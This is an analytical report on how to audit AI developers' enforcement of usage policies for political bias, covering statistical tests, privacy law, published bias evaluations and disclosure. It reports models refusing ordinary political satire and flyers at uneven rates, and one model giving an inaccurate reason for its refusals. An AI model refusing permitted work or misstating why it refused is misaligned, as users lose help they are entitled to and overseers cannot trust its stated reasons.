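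The privacy protection seems fairly strong. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries. In 2026 a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through its distinctive wording. A campaign whose volunteers all used the same unusual prompt might be recognisable in a similar way. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

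Minimum counts protect people's privacy but also hide rare events. Notes reposted on the data-sharing site Baselight give a minimum of 200 conversations per country and 100 per US state for a related dataset on where people use Claude. If a developer required 100 violations on each side before publishing a comparison, it would need at least 250 violations to report a 60/40 split. Readers can also sometimes work out a suppressed number by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, if 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration, even if the system suppresses that figure. Merging small categories before publication would prevent this.

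Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't detect an isolated case of extreme misuse, establish what a user intended, or prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Its privacy rules may also remove clusters about particular public figures or organisations, which would seriously weaken a comparison of parties. The system is also less accurate on harmful subjects, which matter most here. On invented conversations with known subjects, it chose the right category 94% of the time for ordinary subjects but 84% for harmful ones, partly because the harmful test conversations were probably of lower quality.

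The system can still help a developer find biased classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The correlation was 0.71. Where the two measures disagreed, they found classifier mistakes. For instance, the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and Dungeons & Dragons character statistics, and had missed translations of sexually explicit text. A developer could look for the same mismatch in clusters of ordinary campaign work for each party. This wouldn't reveal a bias that Claude's ratings shared with the classifiers.

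Anthropic applies weaker privacy protections when it uses the system to catch rule-breakers. In the safety work that Tamkin and colleagues describe, it turned off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff could trace results to individual accounts. Banning a network of fake accounts requires that kind of tracing. But adding a question about political lean to such an analysis would give those staff a list of users' politics, so a developer should measure lean separately from its investigations.

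### How many conversations a comparison needs

The five or so election violations in Anthropic's sample of 250,000 conversations, a rate of 0.002%, are far too few to compare two sides. Suppose that both sides use the model equally and that side A actually commits 60% of the violations. The developer wants no more than a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting this one (the power). If *p* is side A's share, the number of violations it needs is:

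n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance level and power. With *p* at 0.6, the answer is about 194 violations, or about 9.7 million conversations. Detecting a 70/30 split would take about 47 violations (2.4 million conversations), while a 55/45 split would take about 783 (39 million).

Money is not the main obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 in 2024. At that rate, analysing 9.7 million would cost about $4,700. The developer could also use a simple filter to select conversations about elections, which made up 0.51% of Anthropic's October sample. If all the violations were among them, it would need to examine only about 49,500 closely. Using its enforcement classifier as the filter would be a mistake, because the sample would leave out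 the violations the classifier misses.

The calculation treats violations as independent, but one persistent user may commit many. If each offending account in the sample committed four violations, the developer would need about 194 accounts, or 776 violations, from nearly 39 million conversations. The developer also has to measure the politics of users who follow the rules, because a side that uses the model more will commit more violations even if both sides violate at the same rate.

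These numbers apply to all violations, including those the developer never caught. The developer already has a list of the accounts it banned, so it can estimate the gap in sanctions with much less work, but that estimate won't show why the gap exists.

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Random mistakes in measuring lean make the two sides look more alike, because each side's total absorbs some of the other's violations. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong on both sides, side A's apparent share is:

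apparent share = e + (1 − 2e) × real share

With 20% of labels wrong, a real 60/40 split appears as 56/44. The smaller apparent gap is also harder to detect.

| Labels that are wrong | Apparent split | Apparent ratio | Violations needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60/40 | 1.50 | 194 | 9.7 million |
| 10% | 58/42 | 1.38 | 305 | 15.3 million |
| 20% | 56/44 | 1.27 | 543 | 27.2 million |
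| 30% | 54/46 | 1.17 | 1,225 | 61.3 million |

A 20% error rate also shrinks larger gaps, making a threefold gap look like a ratio of about 1.9. When half the labels are wrong, they contain no information, and any measured gap disappears.

A developer that knows the error rate can reverse the formula. It could estimate the rate by asking a few thousand volunteers which side they support and, with their permission, comparing their answers with the labels on their conversations. The volunteers may be easier to classify than other people, so the correction would be approximate.

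Surveys can also protect people by deliberately adding errors, a technique called randomised response. Each person privately flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "side A" for heads and "side B" for tails. No single answer proves which side a person favours, but the developer knows that 25% of answers will be wrong on average and can correct for them. If 55% of people say "side A", the real share is about 60%. The survey needs roughly four times as many respondents to be as precise as one without added errors.

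Labeling errors that are not random can show a gap between the two sides when none exists. Suppose that each side commits half the violations and the labels are right for ordinary users, but 15% of side B's violators pose as side A's supporters and are labeled as such. Side A will appear to commit 57.5% of the violations, 1.35 times side B's share. A larger sample would not correct this error and would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

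### What European law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bars organisations from processing personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies. The ban probably covers guesses about a person's opinions as well as direct statements of them. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that the article protects information from which someone could deduce a sensitive fact.

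Explicit consent is one exception, and it suits a voluntary survey. Consent must be freely given, so a developer should not ask for a banned user's politics on the appeal form, where people might think the answer affects their chances. Other exceptions cover statistics, scientific research and matters of substantial public interest, but they need a basis in EU or national law, so a company can't rely on them just because it considers its research worthwhile.

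Article 9 of the GDPR contains no general exception for bias testing. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, created one for providers of high-risk AI systems, who may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data and delete it once the bias is corrected. It can't pass the data to anyone else, so using an outside party would be difficult. The Act's high-risk list includes systems for hiring and credit, but a classifier that enforces a chatbot's usage policy is probably not on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models, so a developer would need to check the version now in force. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has a provision for monitoring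 equal treatment, but it covers race, religion, health and sexual orientation, not political opinions.

Anonymous totals fall outside the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines, as Anthropic summarises them, set three tests for anonymity: the data must not single out one person's record, must not be linkable to information about that person elsewhere, and must not support a specific conclusion about an individual. A table counting thousands of conversations on each side could pass. But the developer must process personal conversations to produce it, so Article 9 may apply to the labelling even if the developer deletes every label within seconds. Testing with invented requests avoids this problem because it needs no user data.

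## Testing whether enforcement is biased

Once a developer can estimate how many users it sanctions on each political side, it can test whether its enforcement process causes the gap between them. It needs several tests, because each covers only part of enforcement and can mislead. An audit should first find where the gap arises, then test the stages that widen it.

### Splitting the gap by stage

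In a hypothetical case, a developer has a million accounts on each political side and bans six times as many on side A as on side B. An auditor starts with the violators, leaving innocent users aside, and follows them through each stage of enforcement.

| Stage | Side A | Side B | Ratio at this stage | Gap so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 6,000 | 2,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Detected | 4,500 (75%) | 1,200 (60%) | 1.25 | 3.75 |
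| Confirmed by reviewers | 3,240 (72%) | 720 (60%) | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Banned | 2,160 (67%) | 360 (50%) | 1.33 | 6 |

Side A's users broke the rules three times as often as side B's, and the developer's process then doubled that ratio, because the differences in detection, confirmation and banning rates multiply to 2 (1.25 × 1.2 × 1.33). At side B's rates, side A would have lost 1,080 accounts instead of 2,160. The other 1,080 users had also broken a rule, so an auditor who checked only whether each ban was deserved would find nothing wrong.

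The developer's logs contain the last three rows but not the first, because nobody recorded the violations that went undetected. From the logs alone, an auditor could tell that the developer detected 3.75 times as many violators on side A, but not how much of that gap came from differences in conduct. To separate conduct from detection, the auditor has to look for violations the developer missed.

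A ratio above 1 at a later stage can arise without bias if side A's confirmed violations were more serious, which would justify more bans, so the auditor should compare penalties for violations of similar severity. Adjusting for past strikes is riskier because it can introduce what statisticians call included-variable bias. If the developer detects a larger share of side A's violations than of the other side's, side A's users will have longer records for the same conduct, and adjusting for those records would hide the bias.

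A separate table should show what share of users who broke no rule lost their accounts on each side. If that share is higher on one side, a difference in violation rates can't explain the gap. But the gap may arise because that side does more permitted work that resembles a violation, such as writing campaign messages in bulk.

### Paired tests

A paired test submits two requests that are alike in everything but political side. Suppose an audit team runs 2,000 pairs through a classifier, which blocks only the side A version in 60 pairs and only the side B version in 34. It treats the two versions alike in the other 1,906. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs that came out differently:

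(60 − 34)² ÷ (60 + 34) = 7.2

The p-value is about 0.007, so a classifier with no political bias would produce an imbalance at least this large about 7 times in 1,000.

The p-value does not measure the size of the bias. If the classifier also blocked both versions of 400 pairs, it blocked 460 requests from side A and 434 from side B, a difference of 6%. If it never blocked both versions, it blocked 60 from side A and 34 from side B, a difference of 76%. McNemar's statistic is 7.2 in both cases, so an auditor should also report the total number of requests blocked from each side.

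The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the team produced its 2,000 pairs from 50 templates, a single slogan that the classifier misclassifies could account for 20 of the 60 blocks on side A. Repeating the test with new wording would show whether the problem extends beyond that slogan.

Whether the blocked requests broke a rule also matters. For example, among pairs that broke no rule, the classifier might have blocked only the side A version in 40 and only the side B version in 14, while the pairs that broke a rule split evenly, 20 to 20. The bias would then fall entirely on innocent users, and the combined figures would understate it.

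A paired test gives strong evidence about causes because the auditor controls what differs between the requests, but some political claims have no exact counterpart. Swapping the parties in the claim that Democrats stole the 2020 presidential election produces the claim that Republicans stole an election they lost. A classifier that treats the two differently may be responding to the facts rather than the party. Leaflets about rival tax plans are easier to match, but an audit limited to exact counterparts would leave out many of the most disputed topics. Auditors can have people from both sides rate how well each pair matches before anyone sees the results, then report close and loose matches separately.

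Most paired tests use single requests, so they can't detect bias in a system that bans people for patterns across many conversations. To test such a system, a developer's staff could create matched test accounts and pass them through detection, review and penalties without telling the reviewers. Outsiders would need the developer's permission, since their test accounts would deliberately break the rules.

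### Outcome tests

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test for lending in 1957. He argued that if a bank applies one standard to everybody, its minority borrowers should repay as often as its white borrowers. A higher repayment rate among minority borrowers suggests that the bank accepted only exceptionally safe ones. The equivalent test for usage policies compares precision between the two political sides, as Renault and colleagues in effect did with the helpfulness rates of Community Notes. Lower precision on one side suggests that the developer needed less evidence to sanction users on that side.

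Precision can also differ without any double standard, either because violation rates differ, even when error rates are equal, or because the evidence is clearer for one group than another. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) illustrate this in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* with an example of police searches of drivers. Some white drivers have a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the rest have a 75% chance, while for black drivers the chances are 1% and 50%. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance apply a single standard, but they find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the black drivers. The outcome test would wrongly suggest discrimination against black drivers.

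The same thing could happen with AI accounts. Suppose most violators on side B run crude spam networks, while most on side A write ambiguous drafts. A reviewer might then be 95% sure about a typical case on side B and 60% sure about one on side A. If the developer sanctioned everyone who was more likely than not to be a violator, it would apply the same standard to both sides, but precision would still be very different. This problem, called infra-marginality, arises because precision averages over everyone the developer sanctioned, whereas a double standard shows up in the borderline cases.

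### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues responded with the threshold test, which estimates the standard of evidence itself. It assumes that an officer judges each driver's probability of carrying contraband and searches if that probability exceeds a threshold, which may differ by race. The search rate is then the share of drivers above the threshold, and the success rate is the average probability among those drivers. The test uses a statistical model to estimate the thresholds and distributions of risk that best fit both rates.

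They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Searches of black and white drivers succeeded at similar rates, but the estimated threshold for searching black drivers was less than half that for white drivers. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers succeeded more often (16% against 13%), which would suggest bias against white drivers under the outcome test. But the estimated threshold was lower for black drivers (6% against 9%), so if the threshold test is right, the outcome test got the direction of the bias wrong. A likely explanation is that officers more often saw contraband in plain view when they stopped black drivers.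 Those easy cases would have raised the success rate and hidden the weaker evidence behind other searches.

The threshold test depends heavily on its assumptions. For each group in each department, the model has to estimate three numbers (the average risk, its spread and the threshold) from only two observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues partly compensated for this by assuming that risk varies between groups in a similar way across departments. A developer could treat countries or products as its departments. For *R* groups and *D* departments, the model has 2(D + R − 1) + DR unknowns and 2DR observed rates. With only two political sides, there are always two more unknowns than rates, however many departments there are, so the result would depend more on assumptions that the auditor chose in advance. Adding a third group, such as users with no evident politics, gives more rates than unknowns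 if there are at least five departments.

A version of the threshold test described in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) runs more than a hundred times faster, which removes the computing problem. But *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) warns that the test takes considerable statistical knowledge to understand and carry out. That is a particular disadvantage in a political dispute, where the losing side needs to be able to follow the argument.

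### Combining sanction rates with precision

In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) propose a simpler test, the robust outcome test. Applied to sanctions, it finds a double standard only if one side is sanctioned more often and a smaller share of its sanctions are correct. Neither comparison is reliable alone, but Gaebler and Goel proved that under one condition at least one of them must point the right way, so when they agree, both are right.

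The condition is that, as the evidence that an account broke a rule gets stronger, the share of accounts belonging to side A either keeps rising or keeps falling. This is plausible when violators are about equally hard to identify on both sides, but it can fail when one side's violators are much easier to recognise. Simoiu and colleagues constructed an example in which police searched one group more often than another (71% against 64%) and less successfully (39% against 44%), even though they required less evidence to search the other group.

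Gaebler and Goel tested their method on decisions simulated from real data on lending, law schools, bail and policing. Its conclusive results were nearly always correct, while the ordinary outcome test often suggested discrimination against the favoured group. In data on 2.8 million police stops by 56 Californian agencies, their method indicated discrimination against black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32.

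The robust outcome test would detect some kinds of political bias and miss others. In one of the earlier examples, a developer sanctions 0.9% of innocent users on side A and 0.1% on side B. Side A then has more sanctions and lower precision (47% against 89%), so the test correctly indicates a double standard. If the developer instead catches 80% of side A's violators and 38% of side B's, side A has more sanctions but higher precision (89% against 79%), and the test is inconclusive despite a serious bias. The test is also inconclusive more often when the groups' underlying violation rates differ greatly, which is the situation that most needs testing here.

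All outcome tests need a reliable record of who was guilty. A police search either finds contraband or doesn't, but in many usage-policy cases the only evidence of guilt is a reviewer's judgement. If reviewers confirm flags on side A too readily, the precision of those flags will look high because of the bias the auditor is trying to find. The auditor should therefore measure precision using new reviewers who don't know the original decision.

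### Searching for missed violations

An auditor who looks only at flagged accounts can't tell how many violators enforcement missed. Auditors can instead draw conversations at random, including unflagged ones, and look for violations without using the enforcement classifier. The detection rate is the share of these violations that enforcement had already caught. Suppose auditors find 100 violations on each side, and the developer had caught 75 on side A and 60 on side B. The detection rates are then 75% and 60%, as in the table of stages. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

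At the 0.002% rate that Anthropic found for its election rules, auditors would need about 20 million conversations to find 100 violations on side B and 300 on side A. They can reduce the work by examining most of the conversations that scored just below the classifier's cut-off and only one in 1,000 of the rest. But each violation found in the one-in-1,000 sample then represents about 1,000 violations, so finding a couple more on one side by chance could change the result.

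Finding no violations in a sample isn't much reassurance either. If auditors check 250,000 unflagged conversations and find none, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.0012% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is more than half the overall rate Anthropic reported.

A cheaper method is to plant invented violations for both sides and count how many the system catches on each side. This shows whether the developer can recognise known tactics, but not how it handles tactics the auditors haven't thought of. A second classifier can search real conversations more widely, although it may miss the same violations as the first, especially if the same company trained both.

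### Re-reviewing past decisions

An auditor can test human review by giving old cases to new reviewers without revealing the original decision, and by hiding the political details where the case still makes sense without them. The sample should include users whom the original reviewers cleared, because an audit of bans alone would miss users who should have been banned. Say new reviewers examine 300 bans and 300 cleared cases from each side. They would have cleared 60 of the banned users on side A and 15 on side B, and they would have banned 9 of the cleared users on side A and 45 on side B. The original reviewers were therefore too harsh on side A and too lenient on side B.

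The auditor can also swap the parties in some cases and give each version to different reviewers. This paired test, of people instead of software, shows whether reviewers respond to the political side itself. Neither method can reveal a flaw in the written criteria, because the new reviewers apply the same criteria.

Reversal rates on appeal are a less reliable guide, because one side may appeal more often or bring stronger cases. But the developer already has them, and a sudden change in one side's rate may be an early sign that a new classifier is making errors.

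### Published tests of model answers

Most published audits of AI models test the models' responses. They may cover refusals, which are one layer of enforcement, but not the flags, suspensions, bans and appeals that affect users' accounts.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asked for help with the same issue from opposing perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

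| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic used Claude to grade both Claude and its competitors for political bias. This is a conflict of interest, though two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the Claude grader on 92% of individual judgements, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This matters for enforcement because an evasive answer can deny a user help without looking like a refusal.

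The scores don't show which side got worse help. A model that gave worse help to conservatives in 6% of pairs would score the same as one that gave worse help to liberals in 6%. The refusal rates Anthropic published (5% for Opus 4.1 and 3% for Sonnet 4.5) also combine both sides. If the 5% applies to all 2,700 prompts, that is about 135 refusals, which could have split 70 to 65 or 110 to 25. Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions, so others can run the test and count refusals for each side. The test covers mainly American politics and single exchanges.

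Anthropic's election test from April 2026 is closer to enforcement because it measures compliance with the usage policy. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one. In longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, the figures were 94% and 90%. The 600 prompts pair harmful requests with legitimate ones, rather than left-leaning requests with right-leaning ones, and a test with almost no failures can't show whether failures affect one side more. Even with a perfect score on 300 legitimate requests, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%. A developer that wrongly refused 1% of legitimate election requests could still be refusing many more from one side than the other.

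OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A GPT-5 model scored the responses from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, including unjustified political refusals, which were rare. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older o3 and GPT-4o, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 and 0.107. Strongly charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did.

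That asymmetry may partly reflect the wording. The two charged prompts about the US border may be equally emotional, but they differ in more than their politics. The liberal one accused the government of racism and described children dying, while the conservative one called immigration an invasion and asked why the military wasn't involved.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT use has nothing to do with politics, so the share among political responses must be higher. If 5% of responses concerned politics, up to 0.2% of those could show signs of bias.

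### The Oversight Board's test of ten models

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is the most detailed outside test of refusals. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places, including China and Thailand, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five, including the United States and Taiwan, do not. The models refused 34% of the requests about places that enforce such laws and 14% of the requests about the others.

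| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The size of the difference is uncertain because the whole study, which also included requests for opinions and violent material, covered only ten places, despite collecting 13,524 responses. The board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for permissive ones, with a 95% interval from about 2.8 to 27. Local law can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, a permissive place, but only 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places.

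The models' explanations were sometimes wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write flyers against Xi Jinping and Mohammed bin Salman on the grounds that it didn't target any political leader, but it wrote one against Donald Trump in all five attempts. An auditor should therefore judge a model by how it responds to matched requests, not by the rule it cites.

The board classified the answers with automated labels and checked the labels against 390 responses that people had judged. Two people assessed each response without seeing the other's decision or the automated label, and the automated labels were 97% accurate. This is a good model for re-reviewing bans, although agreement will be lower when reviewers have to judge a user's intentions. The published results still appear to contain an error, because the figures for Google's and DeepSeek's models in the table on Taiwan match the other results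 only if they are swapped.

The comparison is between countries, so it provides no evidence about how the models treat left and right within one country. The board also accessed the models through cloud services with the optional safety filters switched off, so results may differ for people using a consumer app, where the developer adds its own instructions and classifiers.

### Facebook's review of conservative complaints

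The best-known review of political bias in enforcement against users relied on interviews and included no measurements. Facebook hired the law firm Covington & Burling and Jon Kyl, a former Republican senator, to investigate complaints that it was biased against conservatives. *Covington Interim Report* (Kyl, 2019) summarised interviews with about 133 conservative politicians, organisations and individuals. Their concerns fell into six categories: how Facebook ranked posts, what its content rules prohibited, how it enforced them, its advertising rules, how it enforced those, and the politics of its staff.

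Interviewees said Facebook had wrongly removed passages from the Bible and the Declaration of Independence, and smaller organisations said they couldn't get an appeal heard without contacts inside the company. Facebook had also rejected anti-abortion adverts about babies who survived premature birth, because its rule against shocking images covered medical tubes attached to a body. It narrowed the rule to images showing visible pain, distress, blood or bruising.

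A paired test might have missed that problem, because no obvious liberal advert depended on the same kind of image. Interviews help auditors discover rules and mistakes they would not have thought to test. They can't establish how often such mistakes happen or whether liberals experience them too, and Kyl interviewed only conservatives.

People on both sides objected to Facebook's review. Hawley (2019), in *Senator Josh Hawley Statement on Facebook’s Conservative Bias Audit*, called it "a smokescreen disguised as a solution" and wanted a trusted third party to have access to Facebook's algorithm, key documents and moderation protocols. MediaJustice, a civil rights group, complained that the review gave no evidence of actual bias against conservatives. Bluey (2019), in *Jon Kyl Spoke to 133 Conservatives About Facebook Bias*, described it as a survey, which is a more accurate term than "audit".

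### Who should audit, and with what access

Kyl was free to choose the interviewees and reach any conclusion, but this independence was of limited use because the review contained no data on Facebook's decisions. Outside researchers in Anthropic's 2026 pilot had access to data but less independence, since they received detailed results about conversations only after Anthropic had paid for the analysis and reviewed every group of conversations. According to Anthropic, the pilot also left out business and API customers. That is reasonable for research on how people use Claude, but an audit of bans with the same exclusion would miss many campaigns and agencies.

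Both inside and outside auditors have a role. A developer's own staff can test every new classifier before release, provided they don't report to the enforcement or government relations teams. An outside auditor should periodically repeat the main tests, and would need:

- random samples of banned, cleared and unflagged cases, drawn by the auditor
- classifier scores and cut-offs, including those from earlier versions
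- reviewers' instructions and individual decisions
- penalty and appeal records
- permission to submit test requests and run test accounts

The auditor could work on the developer's premises, so that no conversations leave the company. It is harder to keep a paid auditor independent, since a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Meta reduces this problem for its Oversight Board by funding it through an irrevocable trust that Meta doesn't control. A developer could set up a similar trust, or appoint an auditor for a single fixed term.

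Supporters of both sides are more likely to accept a result if they helped design the test. Before anyone sees the data, representatives from each side could agree on the pairs of requests, the sample sizes and the difference that would count as bias. In April, Anthropic said it was working with the Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project on a review of how its models handle free expression. That review concerns the models' behaviour, but these or similar groups could also examine bans.

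Fixing the plan in advance also prevents people from searching for a convenient result. An auditor who tests 20 unbiased rules at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. A simple correction is to divide 5% by 20 and require a p-value below 0.0025. The paired result above, at 0.007, would miss that threshold, so the auditor should repeat the test with new pairs before drawing a conclusion.

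### Matching remedies to findings

The right remedy depends on the stage at which the bias arises.

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The classifier blocks more lawful requests from one side | Retrain it, and reopen past sanctions that relied on the same mistake |
| Enforcement misses more violations on one side | Improve detection there, without relaxing it on the other side |
| New reviewers overturn more bans on one side | Restore those accounts, clarify the criteria and retrain the reviewers |
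| Similar violations lead to different penalties | Adopt a fixed scale and correct penalties still in force |
| Conduct explains the whole gap | Leave enforcement alone, and check whether the rule omits comparable harms |
| The result is inconclusive | Collect a larger sample or use a different test |

The developer should decide before testing how large a difference requires action, because a very large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. A ratio of two might mean four wrongful bans against two, or 4,000 against 2,000, so it makes sense to set thresholds for both the ratio and the number of people affected. Wrongly banned users deserve to have their accounts restored whether or not either threshold is met.

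A developer can often equalize treatment either by raising one side's rates or by lowering the other's. In the six-to-one case, applying side A's rates to both sides would leave 2,160 bans on side A and 720 on side B, while applying side B's rates would leave 1,080 and 360, a three-to-one ratio either way. For detection, the higher rate is usually better, as long as it doesn't catch more innocent people. For review, the blind re-examination shows whether the original reviewers were too harsh on one side, too lenient on the other, or both. For penalties, the developer should follow its published scale.

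After making changes, the developer should repeat the tests with new requests and cases, because a retrained classifier may handle the old examples correctly but fail on similar ones. If the developer's own enforcement stages now treat both sides alike and one side still loses three times as many accounts as the other, adjusting them further to close the gap would introduce a new bias. Anyone who objects to the remaining gap would have to show that the rule itself is unfair.

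## What to publish, and what to hold back

An audit will settle few political arguments if only the developer sees the results. Supporters of the side that loses more accounts need some way to check the developer's explanation, but publishing everything would help rule-breakers avoid detection. Most of what outsiders need to judge fairness is of little use to rule-breakers, so these aims conflict less than they seem to.

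### Who should see what

The main question about any disclosure is whether someone could use it to keep breaking a rule without getting caught. Announcing a ban on networks of fake personas doesn't help anyone run one, but if a developer reveals that its software looks for payment cards shared by ten or more accounts, an operator can put nine accounts on each card.

| Information | Who needs it most | What an evader gains | Who should see it |
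|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and the reasons for them | All users | Little, unless a rule contains a numerical limit | The public |
| Notice of a sanction | The person sanctioned | Some, if it reveals how the developer found the violation | That person and whoever hears the appeal |
| Aggregate figures | Voters, journalists and researchers | Little from totals, more from detailed detection rates | The public, with finer breakdowns for vetted researchers |
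| Case studies | Researchers, other developers and the people targeted | Hints about what exposed earlier operators | The public, without detection methods still in use |
| Audit results | Supporters of both sides | Little, except from weaknesses not yet fixed | The public, after a short delay for those weaknesses |
| Detection details | Auditors | A great deal | A confidential auditor |

A developer should publish the reasons for its rules along with the rules themselves, so that supporters of either side can argue that it has overlooked a comparable harm. Numerical limits are the only part of a rule that can help someone evade it. If a developer announces that nobody may send more than 500 automated messages a day, honest campaigns know what is allowed, but a deceptive operator can stop at 499. OpenAI does not define the word "scaled", which avoids this problem but leaves honest campaigns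 unsure of the limit. A developer could instead publish the limit and keep secret the lower level of activity at which it starts investigating.

Human rights groups and academics launched the Santa Clara Principles, a set of recommendations on content moderation, in 2018 and later expanded them. Twelve large companies, including Google and Meta, have endorsed them. Under the principles, a company should notify everyone it sanctions. It may make exceptions, for spam or malware for example, but it has to state them in its rules. OpenAI commits to less, saying only that it "may notify" users with details and reasons. An exception for professional networks is reasonable, but someone the developer mistakes for a spammer would then hear nothing. Auditors should therefore check a sample of the sanctions that came without a notice.

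Refusals need a different kind of notice. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has led to a refusal, and which country's restriction was responsible. The board warns that a model's own explanation does not reliably show why it refused. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand and cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the board had sent the request from Australia. If a classifier blocked the request, the developer can take the reason from the classifier's records, but if the model refused because of its training, there may be no record of a reason, and it would be more honest to tell the user only that the model declined.

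An operator learns very little from totals, since it already knows which of its own accounts the developer has banned. Detection rates are more sensitive. If a developer revealed that it caught 75% of fake-persona networks in English but 20% in Portuguese, operators would learn to work in Portuguese. The developer could publish the overall rate and share the rates for each language and tactic only with vetted researchers who agree to keep them confidential.

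Case studies let readers judge the conduct behind a ban. A developer can safely publish the number of accounts an operator used and the false stories it spread, but usually not the clue that linked the accounts. It can share that clue privately with other companies, as OpenAI did when it tipped off Anthropic about the Kenyan operator. The choice of cases can look partisan. If a developer describes three networks on one side and none on the other, readers can't tell whether it found only those three or picked the ones it wanted people to read about. It could avoid this suspicion by deciding in advance to describe every political network above a certain size, and by stating how many smaller ones it closed.

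The public needs to see the audit's plan, sample sizes and all its results, including the unfavourable ones, along with a list of anything the auditor asked for and did not get. If the audit finds a tactic that lets operators escape detection, the developer needs time to fix the weakness before anyone publishes it. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days before they disclose a flaw in its software, and an auditor could set a similar deadline so that the delay doesn't become permanent.

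Companies can exaggerate the need for secrecy. Several moderation practitioners interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* said that platforms expect openness to help "bad actors" manipulate their systems. The paper adds that secrecy also keeps experts and the public from suggesting improvements. A related dispute about computer security suggests that general descriptions are fairly safe. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) asked AI companies how they protect their models from theft, and argued that answering in the detail it required would weaken security little or not at all. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information, both gave a sufficient answer. This supports naming the kinds of evidence a developer uses, such as payment records or posting schedules, but not publishing the exact thresholds.

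A developer should also say what it is withholding. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the first edition of the index gave credit on some questions to companies that justified not answering. An enforcement report could similarly list each item it leaves out, the reason, and whether an outside auditor has seen it, so that readers can tell what was withheld deliberately from what was overlooked.

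### What developers publish now

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals for the most basic figures that the Santa Clara Principles call for: how many accounts it banned, how many users appealed and how many bans it reversed. The principles also call for counts by country and by rule, the accuracy of automated detection, and the number of accounts a company restored on its own initiative after noticing a mistake.

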